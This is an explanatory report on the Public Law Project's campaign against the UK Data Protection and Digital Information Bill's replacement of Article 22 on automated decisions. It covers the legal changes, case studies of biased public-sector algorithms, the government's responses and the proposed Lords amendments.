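# The Public Law Project's campaign on automated decisions in the UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, 2023–24

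## What did Article 22 protect, and what would the Bill have changed?

In 2023 and 2024 the Public Law Project (PLP), a UK legal charity, campaigned against a government Bill that would have allowed computers to make many more important decisions about people without human involvement. For more than 30 years, PLP's lawyers and researchers have represented people affected by unlawful state decisions, many of them poor or otherwise disadvantaged. They also train others and lobby on legislation.

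The government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill in March 2023. By the time it reached the House of Lords, it had 157 clauses, on subjects including cookie banners and a map of underground pipes. One clause would have replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept as domestic law after Brexit.

### Article 22 as it stood

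Article 22 of the *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. It applied only to decisions that were made by automated processing alone and had a legal effect on the person or an effect of similar weight.

Article 22 did not define "solely", so organisations relied on guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling* (2022) treated a process as solely automated if no human influenced the outcome, and typing in the data did not count as influence. For example, a factory that sets each shift's pay directly from a productivity monitor is making solely automated decisions. If a clocking-in system flags a late worker but an HR manager reviews the record before issuing a warning, the decision is not solely automated.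 The review had to be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needed discretion to change the result.

A legal effect is one that changes someone's legal status or rights, such as their entitlement to housing benefit. To judge whether another effect was similarly serious, the ICO told organisations to consider how the decision affected a person's finances, health, reputation, job prospects, behaviour or choices. An automatic refusal of online credit would qualify, but a list of recommended television programmes would not.

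There were three exceptions. An organisation could take a solely automated decision if:

- the decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- the person had given explicit consent; or
- domestic law required or authorised the decision, and also laid down suitable measures to protect the person.

The ICO read "necessary" fairly generously. The automated step had to be a targeted and reasonable way of fulfilling the contract, and the least intrusive one that would reasonably work, but it did not have to be essential. Consent was stricter, because the request had to explain that the decision would be entirely automated. In both cases the organisation had to let the person, at the least, obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

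The exception that mattered for public bodies was authorisation by law. In the ICO's view, this did not require an Act expressly allowing automated decisions. A general power in statute or common law could be enough, provided that automation was the most appropriate way to achieve the body's purpose and the body could show that using it was reasonable in all the circumstances. This was the regulator's interpretation, not a court's, but public bodies could use it for planning.

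Parliament set out the matching protections in section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Automated decision-making authorised by law* (2018). The controller (the organisation responsible for the data) had to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it had taken a solely automated decision. The person then had one month to ask the controller to reconsider the decision or take a new one that was not solely automated. The controller had to consider the request, comply with it, and tell the person in writing what steps it had taken and what the outcome was.

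Article 22 also gave extra protection to special category data, a closed list of sensitive information. *Briefing on Clause 14* (2024), by JUSTICE, a law reform organisation that worked with PLP on amendments, lists data about a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, and trade union membership, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex, age, income and home address are not on the list. An organisation could base a solely automated decision on special category data only if one of the three exceptions applied and it also had either the person's explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest, with suitable protections in place.

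### What Articles 22A to 22D would have put in its place

The Bill would have replaced Article 22 with four new Articles. Their wording appears in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation Keeling Schedule*, a copy of the existing law marked up with the proposed changes.

Article 22A would have defined a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which is close to what the ICO already advised. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful would have had to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). The article would have kept the existing test for a significant decision.

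Article 22B kept a restriction only for special category data. It barred solely automated significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on such data unless the person had explicitly consented to the processing, or the decision was both in the substantial public interest and either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This is roughly the old rule for such data. Other solely automated significant decisions would no longer have to fit within an exception.

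The Bill also included a smaller restriction, which concerned the lawful grounds that every use of personal data needs under Article 6 of the UK GDPR. The Bill created a new ground called "recognised legitimate interests", covering purposes such as detecting crime, responding to emergencies and safeguarding vulnerable people. An organisation could not rely on this ground for a solely automated significant decision. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023), the organisation would need another ground, which might be the ordinary "legitimate interests" ground already in the law.

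The Public Law Project's *evidence submission on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (No. 2)* (2023) stated that the Bill would "essentially reverse" the presumption against solely automated decisions and allow them in all contexts except where special category data is used. This is a fair description of the starting point, but it omits the smaller bar and the fact that sensitive data could still be used in such decisions on the conditions just described.

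The safeguards in Article 22C would have applied to every solely automated significant decision, whatever its legal basis. The controller would have needed measures to inform people about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These would have replaced both the short list in Article 22 and the procedure in section 14. A single set of rights would have been simpler, but it lacked the written notice and timetable in section 14. In its notes, the department said only that the information might, "where appropriate", include telling people after a decision had been taken or explaining the logic behind it.

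Article 22D gave the Secretary of State delegated powers, that is, powers to change the law by regulations instead of a new Act. A minister could declare:

- that cases of a given kind do, or do not, involve meaningful human involvement;
- that a type of decision does, or does not, have an effect similar in weight to a legal one; and
- what does, or does not, satisfy the safeguards.

The minister could also add safeguards or vary them. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations but could not amend them. The government said it wanted these powers because technology and public expectations move quickly, and the law might need to be clearer about when the safeguards applied.

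These powers had limits. The minister could remove safeguards that earlier regulations had added, but could only "vary" the four in the Bill itself. Regulations could not declare a decision with a legal effect insignificant, because the relevant power covered only decisions with "similarly significant" effects. Ministers could already amend section 14 by regulations, but that existing power was for providing "suitable measures to safeguard" people. The power over meaningful human involvement had no such purpose written into it. It was arguably the strongest of the three, because a decision that regulations placed outside the definition would lose every safeguard.

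The same clause would have made parallel changes for the police and other law enforcement bodies, which follow a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018. New sections 50A to 50D would have replaced sections 49 and 50. The main differences from the general rules were that only decisions with an adverse effect counted as significant, and that a force could withhold the safeguards where necessary, for instance, to avoid obstructing an inquiry or to protect national security. The force itself would then have had to reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

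### A stopped benefit under both sets of rules

An invented case shows what the Bill would have changed in practice. Overnight, a council's system compares the address and income on a claimant's file with another set of records, finds a mismatch and stops their means-tested benefit. No official looks at the file, and the data contain nothing about health, ethnicity or any other special category.

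Under either regime this is a solely automated decision with a legal effect. The ICO used automatic assessment of benefit entitlement as an example. The regimes first differ in what the council must establish before it switches the system on.

Under Article 22, the council needed an exception to stop the benefit by a fully automated decision. The exception for contracts did not apply, because a benefit of this kind is a statutory entitlement. Consent has to be freely given, which is hard to say of someone who needs the money for rent. That left authorisation by law. The council would have had to identify its power to run the benefit, satisfy itself that a fully automated stop was the most appropriate way to use that power, and be able to show that this was reasonable. It also had to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people affected and how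 to reduce them.

Under the Bill, the council would not have needed an exception. It would have had to check that the system used no special category data and did not rely on the new "recognised legitimate interests" ground, and to set up the four safeguards. It would still have needed a lawful ground under Article 6, most likely the one for public tasks. For high-risk processing, it would still have had to write a risk assessment, but the list of required contents would have been shorter: the purposes, whether the processing was necessary, the risks and how the council planned to mitigate them.

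The claimant's rights after the payment stops also differ. Under section 14 the council had to promptly tell the claimant in writing that a computer had made the decision. The claimant had a month from receiving the letter to ask for a reconsideration or a fresh decision with a person involved. The council then normally had a month to respond, with up to two more if the request was complex. Under Article 22C the claimant could make representations, ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision, but the Article itself did not specify when or in what form the council had to tell them about the decision.

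JUSTICE objected that neither the Bill nor its accompanying papers set timescales, and that there was no obligation to provide any safeguard before the decision was made. The first objection is strong for a claimant living without the money in the meantime. The second needs some qualification, because Section 14 did not require warning of a particular decision either. Under both regimes, the council also had a general duty, when it collected the claimant's data, to disclose that it used automated decision-making and to give meaningful information about the logic. The Bill's change at this earlier stage was to remove the council's need to justify full automation under Article 22.

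A council with a clear statutory power could perhaps have run the same system under Article 22, so the Bill would not necessarily have made an unlawful decision lawful here. PLP described the old law as a prohibition and listed decisions "provided for in law" among its exceptions, but for public bodies with broad powers that exception could cover many decisions. Organisations with no such power had more to gain from the Bill. An employer that rejects job applicants based solely on an online test, for example, would no longer have had either to show that this was necessary for a contract or to obtain explicit consent.

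Small changes to the facts would change which rules apply. If the benefit were for disabled people and the system used any health data, Article 22B would apply, and the council would have to show a substantial public interest or obtain explicit consent. If an official reviewed each mismatch and had real discretion to continue the payment, the decision would be only partly automated, so neither Article 22 nor the new safeguards would apply, although the rest of data protection law would. That gap existed before the Bill, and PLP wanted Parliament to close it.

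### The Bill's progress to April 2024

The clause changed number as MPs added others in front of it, which makes documents from the period confusing to read together. It was clause 11 in the Bill of March 2023 and in PLP's evidence that May. It became clause 12 during the Commons stages and clause 14 in the version that went to the Lords.

The dates below come from Woodhouse's House of Commons Library briefing, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023), and from *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill 2022-23*, a Parallel Parliament page that tracks the Bill's stages.

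- **18 July 2022:** The government introduced a first Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the 2022 Bill).
- **5 September 2022:** Ministers called off its second reading, the first full debate, after the Conservative Party elected Liz Truss as leader. They said they wanted to consider the Bill further.
- **8 March 2023:** The government withdrew the 2022 Bill and introduced the Bill, much of it the same. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, said it would boost the economy by £4.7 billion over ten years.
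- **17 April 2023:** The Bill had its second reading in the Commons. MPs also agreed that it could carry over into the next session.
- **10 to 23 May 2023:** A committee of MPs took evidence and went through the Bill line by line over eight sittings. Labour forced votes on a series of amendments, mostly to the data protection clauses, and lost them all.
- **8 November 2023:** The Bill returned in the new session, without "(No. 2)" in its title.
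- **29 November 2023:** The Commons completed its remaining stages in a single day.
- **6 and 19 December 2023:** The Bill had its first and second readings in the Lords.
- **20 March to 24 April 2024:** Peers examined it in committee over seven days.

Peers had tabled amendments for the next stage by 22 May, but the Bill fell with the 2024 general election before they could debate them.

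## Why did PLP say the change would harm people?

Alexandra Sinclair, a PLP research fellow, set out the organisation's objections on 10 May 2023 in oral evidence to the committee of MPs examining the Bill. PLP also sent written evidence that month to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in which MPs and peers check Bills against human rights law.

The Public Law Project reasoned that reversing the presumption in Article 22 would lead organisations to take many more significant decisions without human review. Automated systems have a higher risk of bias, so more people would suffer discrimination. Many could not prove it, because they would not know how the system worked or even that an organisation had used one.

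The government agreed with PLP that the number of automated decisions might rise, though PLP did not estimate by how much. In its human rights memorandum on the Bill, the government expected the increase to come mainly from private organisations, because public bodies would generally keep using the grounds that Article 22 already gave them. If so, the clause would have affected decisions by public authorities, PLP's field, less than PLP suggested.

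### How ordinary data can discriminate

PLP thought the Bill's restriction on special category data left out a great deal, because a system can treat an ethnic group worse without holding any data on ethnicity. It can do this through a proxy, which is other data that closely tracks ethnicity. PLP's example was the postcode, which can stand in for race in segregated areas.

Postcodes can also create a feedback loop. PLP illustrated the risk with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham police used to score people's likelihood of reoffending. If officers concentrate on areas a model rates high-risk, they will arrest more people there. Those arrests then enter the data for the next version of the model, which rates the same areas even higher. PLP presented this as a danger and did not show that it had happened in Durham.

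JUSTICE gave peers the same argument about proxies in March 2024, with more direct evidence. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal sentencing, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants, although it does not take race as an input. Amazon's experimental recruitment tool had no separate field for sex but began to discriminate by sex, repeating the pattern of a mostly male workforce.

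This is the best-supported part of the case against the clause. However, human review may not correct the bias, because an official looking at one file may see nothing wrong with it. The bias appears only when someone compares results across thousands of files.

### Challenging a system that nobody mentioned

People cannot contest an automated decision if they do not know that it was automated. PLP said that the Home Office did not tell couples when an automated tool had flagged their marriage for investigation as a possible sham. Without knowing the tool's criteria, a couple could hardly argue that the criteria were discriminatory.

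PLP called the duty to tell people about solely automated decisions an important safeguard, but worried that ministers could later vary it. A minister assured MPs that people would receive the information as soon as practicable after the decision, including what they needed to contest it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2023). The proposed Article did not include this deadline.

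PLP thought that two other parts of the Bill would make systems harder to challenge. The first dealt with subject access requests, which people use to see the data an organisation holds about them. Existing law let an organisation refuse a request that was "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Bill changed this to "vexatious or excessive" and required organisations to consider, among other things, their own resources. In her oral evidence, Sinclair pointed out that drivers for Uber and Ola had used these requests to uncover breaches of their employment rights. The requests were also the only way to check an entry in the Metropolitan Police's gangs database, which did not clearly separate victims of crime from perpetrators.

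The second change shortened data protection impact assessments. PLP objected mainly to losing the description of how a system processes data, which can include its data sources and how it interacts with human decision-makers. In a court case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, the assessment had supplied key information. Sinclair told MPs that assessments would have to record essentially only the purpose of the processing. This was an overstatement, since PLP's own written evidence lists necessity, risks and mitigation among the remaining contents.

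Both changes would have applied whether or not a human was involved in the decision, so they could have affected people whom Article 22 had never protected, including many in PLP's examples.

### The human rights argument

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, including personal data. A public authority may interfere with this right only if the law allows it, the aim is legitimate and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. Article 14 prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of other Convention rights. Someone complaining about a biased algorithm would therefore usually have to show first that its use of their data came within Article 8.

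PLP cited Article 8 mainly to oppose the subject access changes and Article 14 to oppose the automated decisions clause. It warned of "systemic breaches" of Article 8 but said only that the automated decisions clause had "implications" under Article 14.

The government considered the clause compatible with both Articles. It relied on a Supreme Court ruling that legislation is compatible if public bodies can operate it without unjustified interference in all or most cases. It also noted that Convention rights do not usually bind private organisations, which it expected to take most of the extra decisions. This is a strong legal answer, but it does little to help someone refused a loan by a bank's biased system, who would have to rely on equality or data protection law instead.

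The Joint Committee used much of PLP's evidence. Harman (2023), the committee's chair, wrote to Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, on 20 July. The letter cited PLP on subject access, on the harm that automated decisions can cause even when they don't use special category data, and on the risk of bias being "baked in". It also repeated PLP's central point that the clause effectively reversed a presumption. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner had given the committee another example of machine error, in which a traffic camera identified a person as a vehicle.

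PLP wanted Parliament to keep the prohibition in Article 22, but the committee did not go that far. Harman wrote that if the government relaxed the restrictions, it needed safeguards that could expose errors and discrimination, and effective action against organisations that failed to provide those safeguards. She also suggested that public authorities trial significant systems and submit them to independent scrutiny before introducing them. The committee called the change to the subject access threshold "relatively minor" but asked the government to reconsider it.

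The government's reply is dated 22 August 2023. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Correspondence from the Minister for Data and Digital Infrastructure to the Committee* (2024) gives its publication date as 3 May 2024, after peers had finished examining the Bill in committee.

### Do PLP's examples fit the clause?

PLP drew on seven main cases. Several involved serious harm, but in most of them it is doubtful whether the Bill would have changed the legal position.

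| System | What it did | Was the decision solely automated? | What would the Bill have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Matched data and demanded repayment of benefits | Yes, on PLP's account | Nothing in Australia; a British version would no longer have needed an Article 22 exception |
| A-level algorithm, 2020 | Decided exam grades during the pandemic | Arguable, because teachers supplied some of the inputs | If solely automated, it would no longer have needed an exception |
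| SyRI, Netherlands | Combined personal records to detect benefit fraud | Unclear from PLP's account | Nothing in the Netherlands; the effect on a British version would depend on the human role |
| Sham marriage tool | Selected couples for investigation | Possibly the selection, but not the investigation | Little, unless selection alone was a significant decision |
| Universal Credit fraud tool | Flagged claims for review | Unclear whether officials decided to suspend payments | Potentially a lot if suspension was automatic, otherwise little |
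| Visa streaming tool | Sorted applications by risk for officials | No, if officials genuinely reviewed them | Little, unless officials merely followed the rating |
| HART, Durham | Scored people's risk of reoffending for custody officers | No, if officers used their own judgement | Little; separate rules cover the police |

Australia's Robodebt system fits PLP's argument best. In its written evidence, PLP said that the system had wrongly sought repayment from over 300,000 people, citing a 2022 article by the legal scholar Karen Yeung. Sinclair told MPs that it had made over 500,000 incorrect decisions. Both figures could be right, since one counts people and the other counts decisions, but PLP gave them before a royal commission had finished investigating the system. Sinclair also said that the system had told people they had committed benefit fraud, whereas the written evidence described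 demands for repayment.

Sinclair suggested that a prohibition like Article 22 might have prevented the scandal. It would at least have made a British agency justify full automation, but it might not have stopped the scheme, because the ICO accepted that a general statutory power could authorise solely automated decisions.

The A-level algorithm shows how much damage a system can do without using special category data. Sinclair noted in the *Law Gazette* that some students initially missed out on university places. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) accepted that the results had differed by race and sex. DSIT's *Public Sector Equality Duty assessment for Data Protection and Digital Information (No.2)* attributed this to differences between the pupils at different schools, which the precautions against bias had not overcome. But the Article 22 restriction was in force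 at the time, so the case is also evidence that it gave little protection in practice.

SyRI shows how apparently harmless data can cause problems. PLP mentioned that it used data on household water consumption, and JUSTICE's list of its data includes addresses, tax, work, education, pensions and housing. In 2020 the Hague District Court found that the system violated Article 8 of the Convention. The Bill would not have changed Article 8, so a similar challenge to a British public body would still have been possible.

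Whether Article 22 covers the sham marriage tool depends largely on which decision is considered. The tool might select couples for investigation without human involvement, and an official might then decide whether each marriage is genuine. Article 22 would cover the selection only if being investigated affected a couple about as seriously as a change in their legal rights. PLP did not argue this point.

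PLP's evidence of unequal treatment was stronger. A Home Office graph showed that the tool flagged about 10% of Indian couples and 15% of Pakistani couples, but 20% to 25% of Bulgarian and Greek couples. PLP added that Bulgarians and Greeks accounted for far fewer of the marriages, but this does not itself show bias because the percentages already allow for the size of each group. A tribunal accepted that, on the face of it, the tool discriminated indirectly, meaning that applying the same criteria to everyone appeared to put some groups at a disadvantage. The Home Office could still try to justify such a difference.

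The evidence about Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was weaker. The Work Rights Centre, a charity that advises migrants, told PLP that 39 clients had reported suspended payments since August 2021, and that around 35 of them were Bulgarian. The MP Kate Osamor told Parliament that payments to 29 Bulgarians in her constituency had stopped during fraud investigations, and that one constituent went without benefits for 11 months. These accounts justify an inquiry, but people who seek help from one charity or MP are not a representative sample of claimants. PLP was suitably cautious in writing that the tool "may" have a disproportionate impact.

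The **visa streaming tool** put applicants of certain nationalities straight into the red category. It sorted everyone else into red, amber or green using risk profiles that also included nationality. Officials then decided the applications. At the Sheffield office, their daily target was 55 green applications or 18 red ones, which allowed about three times as long for each red case. At Croydon in 2019, officials refused 45% of red applications and 0.5% of green ones.

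A tool that correctly identified weak applications would also produce that gap, so the gap does not prove that officials deferred to the colours. PLP had better evidence in the Home Office's guidance, which PLP said showed officials treating the rating as a default assessment of risk. If they did no more than that, their involvement was hardly meaningful and Article 22 might have applied after all. The Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove challenged it in court.

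HART helped custody officers decide whom to refer to a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. It used 34 predictors, of which 29 were about past offending and the others included age, gender and the first part of the postcode. People it rated as moderate risk were eligible for Checkpoint, but those it rated as high risk were not. The government noted in its memorandum that police rarely used solely automated decisions, so a tool that advises officers is probably more typical of police practice than one that replaces them.

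PLP recommended going further than the existing law by extending safeguards to decisions in which automation played a significant role, even if a person reviewed the result. Organisations would have to disclose that they used a system, how it worked and what part it played. Sinclair explained in her article that a nominal reviewer was not enough because people tend to trust a computer's output too much, which is known as automation bias. She also conceded that a prohibition on solely automated decisions was no "panacea". The seven cases support extending the safeguards better than they support keeping Article 22 as it was.

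### The government's defence

Viscount Camrose, the minister answering for the clause in the Lords, said on 25 March that it would clarify the rules "without watering down any of the protections for data subjects" (Parallel Parliament, *Grand Committee*, 2024). He said that uncertainty about the existing law put organisations off using automation, even where they could do so safely. He argued that clearer rules would give them confidence and lead to safer systems, wider use, and higher productivity in the public and private sectors. People could still ask for a human to review a significant decision.

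Two days later Camrose rejected the suggestion that the Bill was "loosening" safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024) for 27 March. He said detailed rules encourage organisations to follow a process, whereas a law focused on outcomes leads them to take more responsibility for the results and look for the protections that suit them best. When Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked for an example, he cited the Bill's plan to replace data protection officers with "senior responsible individuals". Labour's Baroness Jones asked where the outcomes were written down, and he replied that there was no single list for the whole Bill.

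The argument for regulating outcomes does not suit this clause very well, because the clause's safeguards were also procedures: telling people about the decision, hearing from them and reviewing it. The clause did not set a standard of accuracy or fairness that a system had to meet. The argument does have some merit in general, since an organisation can complete every form and still run a harmful system.

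Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, objected that safeguards were no substitute for the right not to be subject to an automated decision. Camrose answered that people could still object to such decisions and that the right had never been absolute. He was right that Article 22 already had exceptions, but the bill would have loosened the rule by letting organisations make automated decisions using ordinary personal data without needing an exception.

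In its own assessments, the government also acknowledged risks that Camrose did not address in his denial. It accepted in its human rights memorandum that AI systems can reproduce and worsen existing discrimination, and that wider use of automated decisions could lead to discrimination under Article 14. In its equality assessment, DSIT acknowledged that automated decisions had historically done disproportionate harm to people with protected characteristics, such as race. It said that, without mitigation, the changes could perpetuate inequalities.

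DSIT's proposed mitigation combined the government's AI policy, testing for bias, and existing duties under equality and human rights law. Ministers also planned regulations to let organisations use sensitive data to find and correct bias, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*. This was sensible because it is hard to check whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. JUSTICE was not persuaded that the measures in the equality assessment would deal with the flawed data that systems learn from.

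Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the committee that the Bill's impact assessment put compliance savings from AI and machine learning at only about £7.3 million, out of a total of £295 million. Those figures exclude productivity gains, the main benefit Camrose claimed. He expected some of those gains to come from the public sector, although the human rights memorandum had predicted that mainly private organisations would make the additional decisions.

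The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, viewed the Bill more favourably than PLP did. According to Harman's letter, he had welcomed it and believed that changes since the 2022 Bill protected his office's independence. His endorsement did not specifically address automated decisions. In oral evidence to MPs, he agreed that well-informed citizens were best placed to enjoy their data rights. But he said that the complexity of the digital world put them at a disadvantage, so they needed strong advocates such as the ICO (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2023).

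## What did PLP and its allies ask Parliament to enact, and how did ministers answer?

PLP first asked Parliament to delete the clause on automated decisions. By March 2024 it was instead asking for new duties on public bodies, which Parliament could have enacted whether or not it kept the clause.

### How PLP's requests changed

In its first briefing, on the 2022 Bill, PLP asked Parliament to remove the clause, then numbered 11, and keep Article 22 (Sinclair, Kazim and colleagues, 2022). PLP published it on 5 September 2022, the day ministers called off the debate it was meant for.

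On 7 March 2023, the day before the government introduced the Bill, PLP and 25 other organisations urged Donelan in a letter to "scrap this bill and begin again" (Open Rights Group, *DPDI Bill UK civil society letter*, 2023). PLP made narrower requests in its own evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights that May. It recommended keeping Article 22 and giving ministers a power only to add safeguards.

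By November PLP had softened its position on this clause. In *PLP Briefing DPDI Bill Report Stage* (2023), it asked MPs to amend what was now clause 12 "so that it does not weaken existing protections". Such an amendment would probably have left little of the clause except the definition of meaningful human involvement, since the clause's main purpose was to relax the restriction. PLP still wanted to remove the clauses on subject access requests and impact assessments, and to remove or narrow several delegated powers.

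MPs debated the Bill the next day, 29 November. According to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023), more than 150 pages of amendments, mainly the government's, had appeared only a few days earlier. Most of the 209 votes for sending the Bill back to committee came from Labour, the SNP, the Liberal Democrats and the DUP, but the motion failed. None of the day's votes restored the presumption against automated decisions, and the clause went to the Lords.

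For the Lords committee stage, JUSTICE and Public Law Project's *Briefing on Safe, Responsible and Transparent Automated Decision Making* (2024) asked peers to support five new clauses that Lord Clement-Jones wanted to insert after clause 14, as the clause was now numbered. The joint briefing did not ask peers to delete clause 14, but JUSTICE did so in a separate briefing of its own, sent at the same time.

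PLP therefore did not endorse the campaign for deletion in the Lords, although it had asked for deletion in 2022. The new clauses also fitted its evidence better, because they would have covered partly automated decisions.

### Who else opposed the change?

JUSTICE, PLP's co-author, was its closest ally. The other signatories of the March 2023 letter included Open Rights Group, Big Brother Watch, Liberty, Privacy International and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants. They agreed that the Bill would remove people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Signing the letter did not commit them to PLP's later proposals.

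Some of them also lobbied separately. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Data Protection and Digital Information 2.0 Bill* (2023) criticised ministers' powers over automated decisions, and Open Rights Group's *Data Bill Will Set Back UK Economy and Rights* (2023) argued more broadly that the Bill weakened data rights and scrutiny.

Other organisations reached similar conclusions without signing the letter. On behalf of Connected by Data, which campaigns for people to have more say over data, Tennison told MPs in *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* that the Bill undermined existing safeguards. In its *ODI briefing Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Lords Committee Stage*, the Open Data Institute objected to the weaker protection and to the lack of compulsory transparency about public-sector algorithms. The British Medical Association warned peers that clause 14 could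 erode trust in AI. Mary Towers of the TUC, the trade union federation, gave evidence to MPs on the same afternoon as Sinclair, on a different panel.

Labour's Amendment 109 would have kept section 14 of the Data Protection Act and entitled people to a personalised explanation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, contributed evidence for it. The institute's surveys had found public demand for more transparency, and lawyers it commissioned had concluded that the general explanations required by existing law did not help people understand how a decision had affected them. Camrose, the minister, replied that one set of safeguards for all cases would be simpler, and that Article 22C already required organisations to provide information about decisions. But that information need not include the reasons for a decision in a particular person's case.

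### A duty to prevent harm

Amendment 76, in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, was the most ambitious of the five new clauses. It would have required public authorities to have "due regard" to ensuring that their automated systems were responsible and minimised harm to individuals and society.

Five of the clause's eight principles came from the government's own AI White Paper: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. The other three were proportionality, human rights, and protection of democracy and the rule of law.

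An authority would also have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before buying or using a system, and update it if the system's function or scope changed. It would have had to describe the system, compare its benefits with its risks, explain what it had done to reduce those risks, and publish the result in an accessible form. Independent outsiders would have examined both the assessment and the system's accuracy. Canada already required such assessments for public-sector systems.

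JUSTICE and PLP compared the main duty to the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010. A duty of due regard requires an authority to consider something properly but does not dictate what it decides. An authority could have considered the risks, published its assessment and still gone ahead with a harmful system. The assessment was the stronger part of the proposal because it would have given claimants and their lawyers a document to challenge.

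The duty would have covered partly automated decisions and systems that used no personal data. JUSTICE and PLP cited Horizon, the faulty Post Office accounting software that led to the wrongful prosecution of sub-postmasters, to show why this mattered. They argued that the government relied on regulators to apply its AI principles, but the ICO had no authority over non-personal data. Public bodies using such data could therefore choose whether to follow the principles.

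The drafting was very broad. An "automated decision system" included any formula "using computation" to aid a human decision affecting someone's welfare, rights or freedoms. Read literally, the definition covers a spreadsheet that a housing officer uses to add up a tenant's income. The duty would also have applied to private companies whenever they used data collected or held by a public authority, so it could have covered many businesses with no public role.

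Camrose answered all five new clauses together on 27 March. He said that AI was already subject to data protection, employment, human rights, and health and safety law, and that regulators would apply the White Paper's principles within their areas (debate on Parallel Parliament). He did not raise the problems described above, and he did not deal separately with the duty of due regard or with JUSTICE and PLP's objection that the principles were optional.

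### Making transparency compulsory

The other four new clauses concerned the ATRS, the government's template for publishing details of algorithmic tools. The government launched it in November 2021 and left it voluntary, although its own data ethics advisers had recommended a mandatory transparency duty.

Few public bodies used the ATRS. JUSTICE and PLP counted seven reports by March 2024, only one of them published since 2022. The Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions had never submitted one, although both had tools within the standard's scope. When Sinclair gave evidence to MPs in May 2023, the government had published six reports, while PLP's TAG register listed more than 40 systems, though some of these may have fallen outside the ATRS.

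JUSTICE and PLP asked peers to try four versions of a legal duty, in the order shown below. Each version allowed exemptions to protect investigations, policing and security.

| Amendment | Who would have had to publish reports? | Could ministers delay the duty? | Why was it next in line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Government departments, other public authorities and anyone exercising a public function | No | First choice |
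| 77 | Departments first, then the other bodies | Yes, for bodies other than departments, if they gave Parliament reasons every six months | For use if ministers wanted to phase the duty in |
| 78 | The same bodies as amendment 74 | No | For use if ministers thought the ATRS too new to name in law |
| 75 | Departments, public authorities and contractors using public data | Yes, for all of them, if they gave Parliament reasons every six months | Last resort |

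The list is in order of preference, but the third choice, amendment 78, was stronger than the first, amendment 74, in one respect: it was not limited to tools that processed personal data. Amendment 78 set out what a report had to contain, including the tool's purpose, its data, the role of human decision-makers and the known risks, and did not mention the ATRS.

JUSTICE and PLP included amendment 78 because a similar duty had been rejected in the Commons. Stephanie Peacock, Labour's spokesperson on the Bill, proposed it in May 2023. Sir John Whittingdale, then the minister, rejected it, saying that the ATRS was "still a maturing standard" and that putting it into law could stop it keeping up with technology. JUSTICE and PLP replied that this objection no longer applied because the government had since completed a successful pilot, approved a version for use across government and promised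 to make it a requirement for departments.

Camrose still made almost the same objection, saying that legislating "prematurely" could make the standard less adaptable. This was a fair objection to amendment 74, which defined the ATRS as a standard published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a body that had already changed its name. Amendment 78 avoided this problem, but Camrose gave no separate reason for rejecting it.

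Camrose mainly argued that a law was unnecessary because government policy would soon require departments to use the ATRS. He said that the announcement had already led to more reports being prepared and that DSIT had contacted every department. When Clement-Jones asked on 25 March who would make sure that departments complied, Camrose replied, "I must confess that I do not know the answer," according to Parallel Parliament. Two days later he said that the government would check compliance, but he did not say what would happen to a department that published nothing. This was a weak answer, given that the Home Office had not submitted a single report in more than two years.

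Lord Kamall, a Conservative former health minister, supported the transparency amendments but said publication alone might not help people. He had once asked officials for the algorithm behind a medicine-pricing scheme and received 100 pages. Camrose also said a published report would not give anyone new rights, although it could help people understand the rights they had.

### When a computer influences a human decision

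Another group of Clement-Jones's amendments would have extended the safeguards to public authorities' decisions that "meaningfully involve" automated processing. They were close to what PLP had recommended in May 2023, although the joint briefing did not cover them.

For law enforcement, Amendment 60 defined automation as meaningfully involved if a different decision "might have been reached" had the decision-maker not considered the computer's output. For example, a custody officer might see that HART, the Durham police tool, has rated someone high-risk and refuse them a place on the rehabilitation programme. If the officer might have offered the place without seeing the rating, the decision would have met the test. The safeguards would then have applied, provided that the refusal was serious enough to count as a significant decision.

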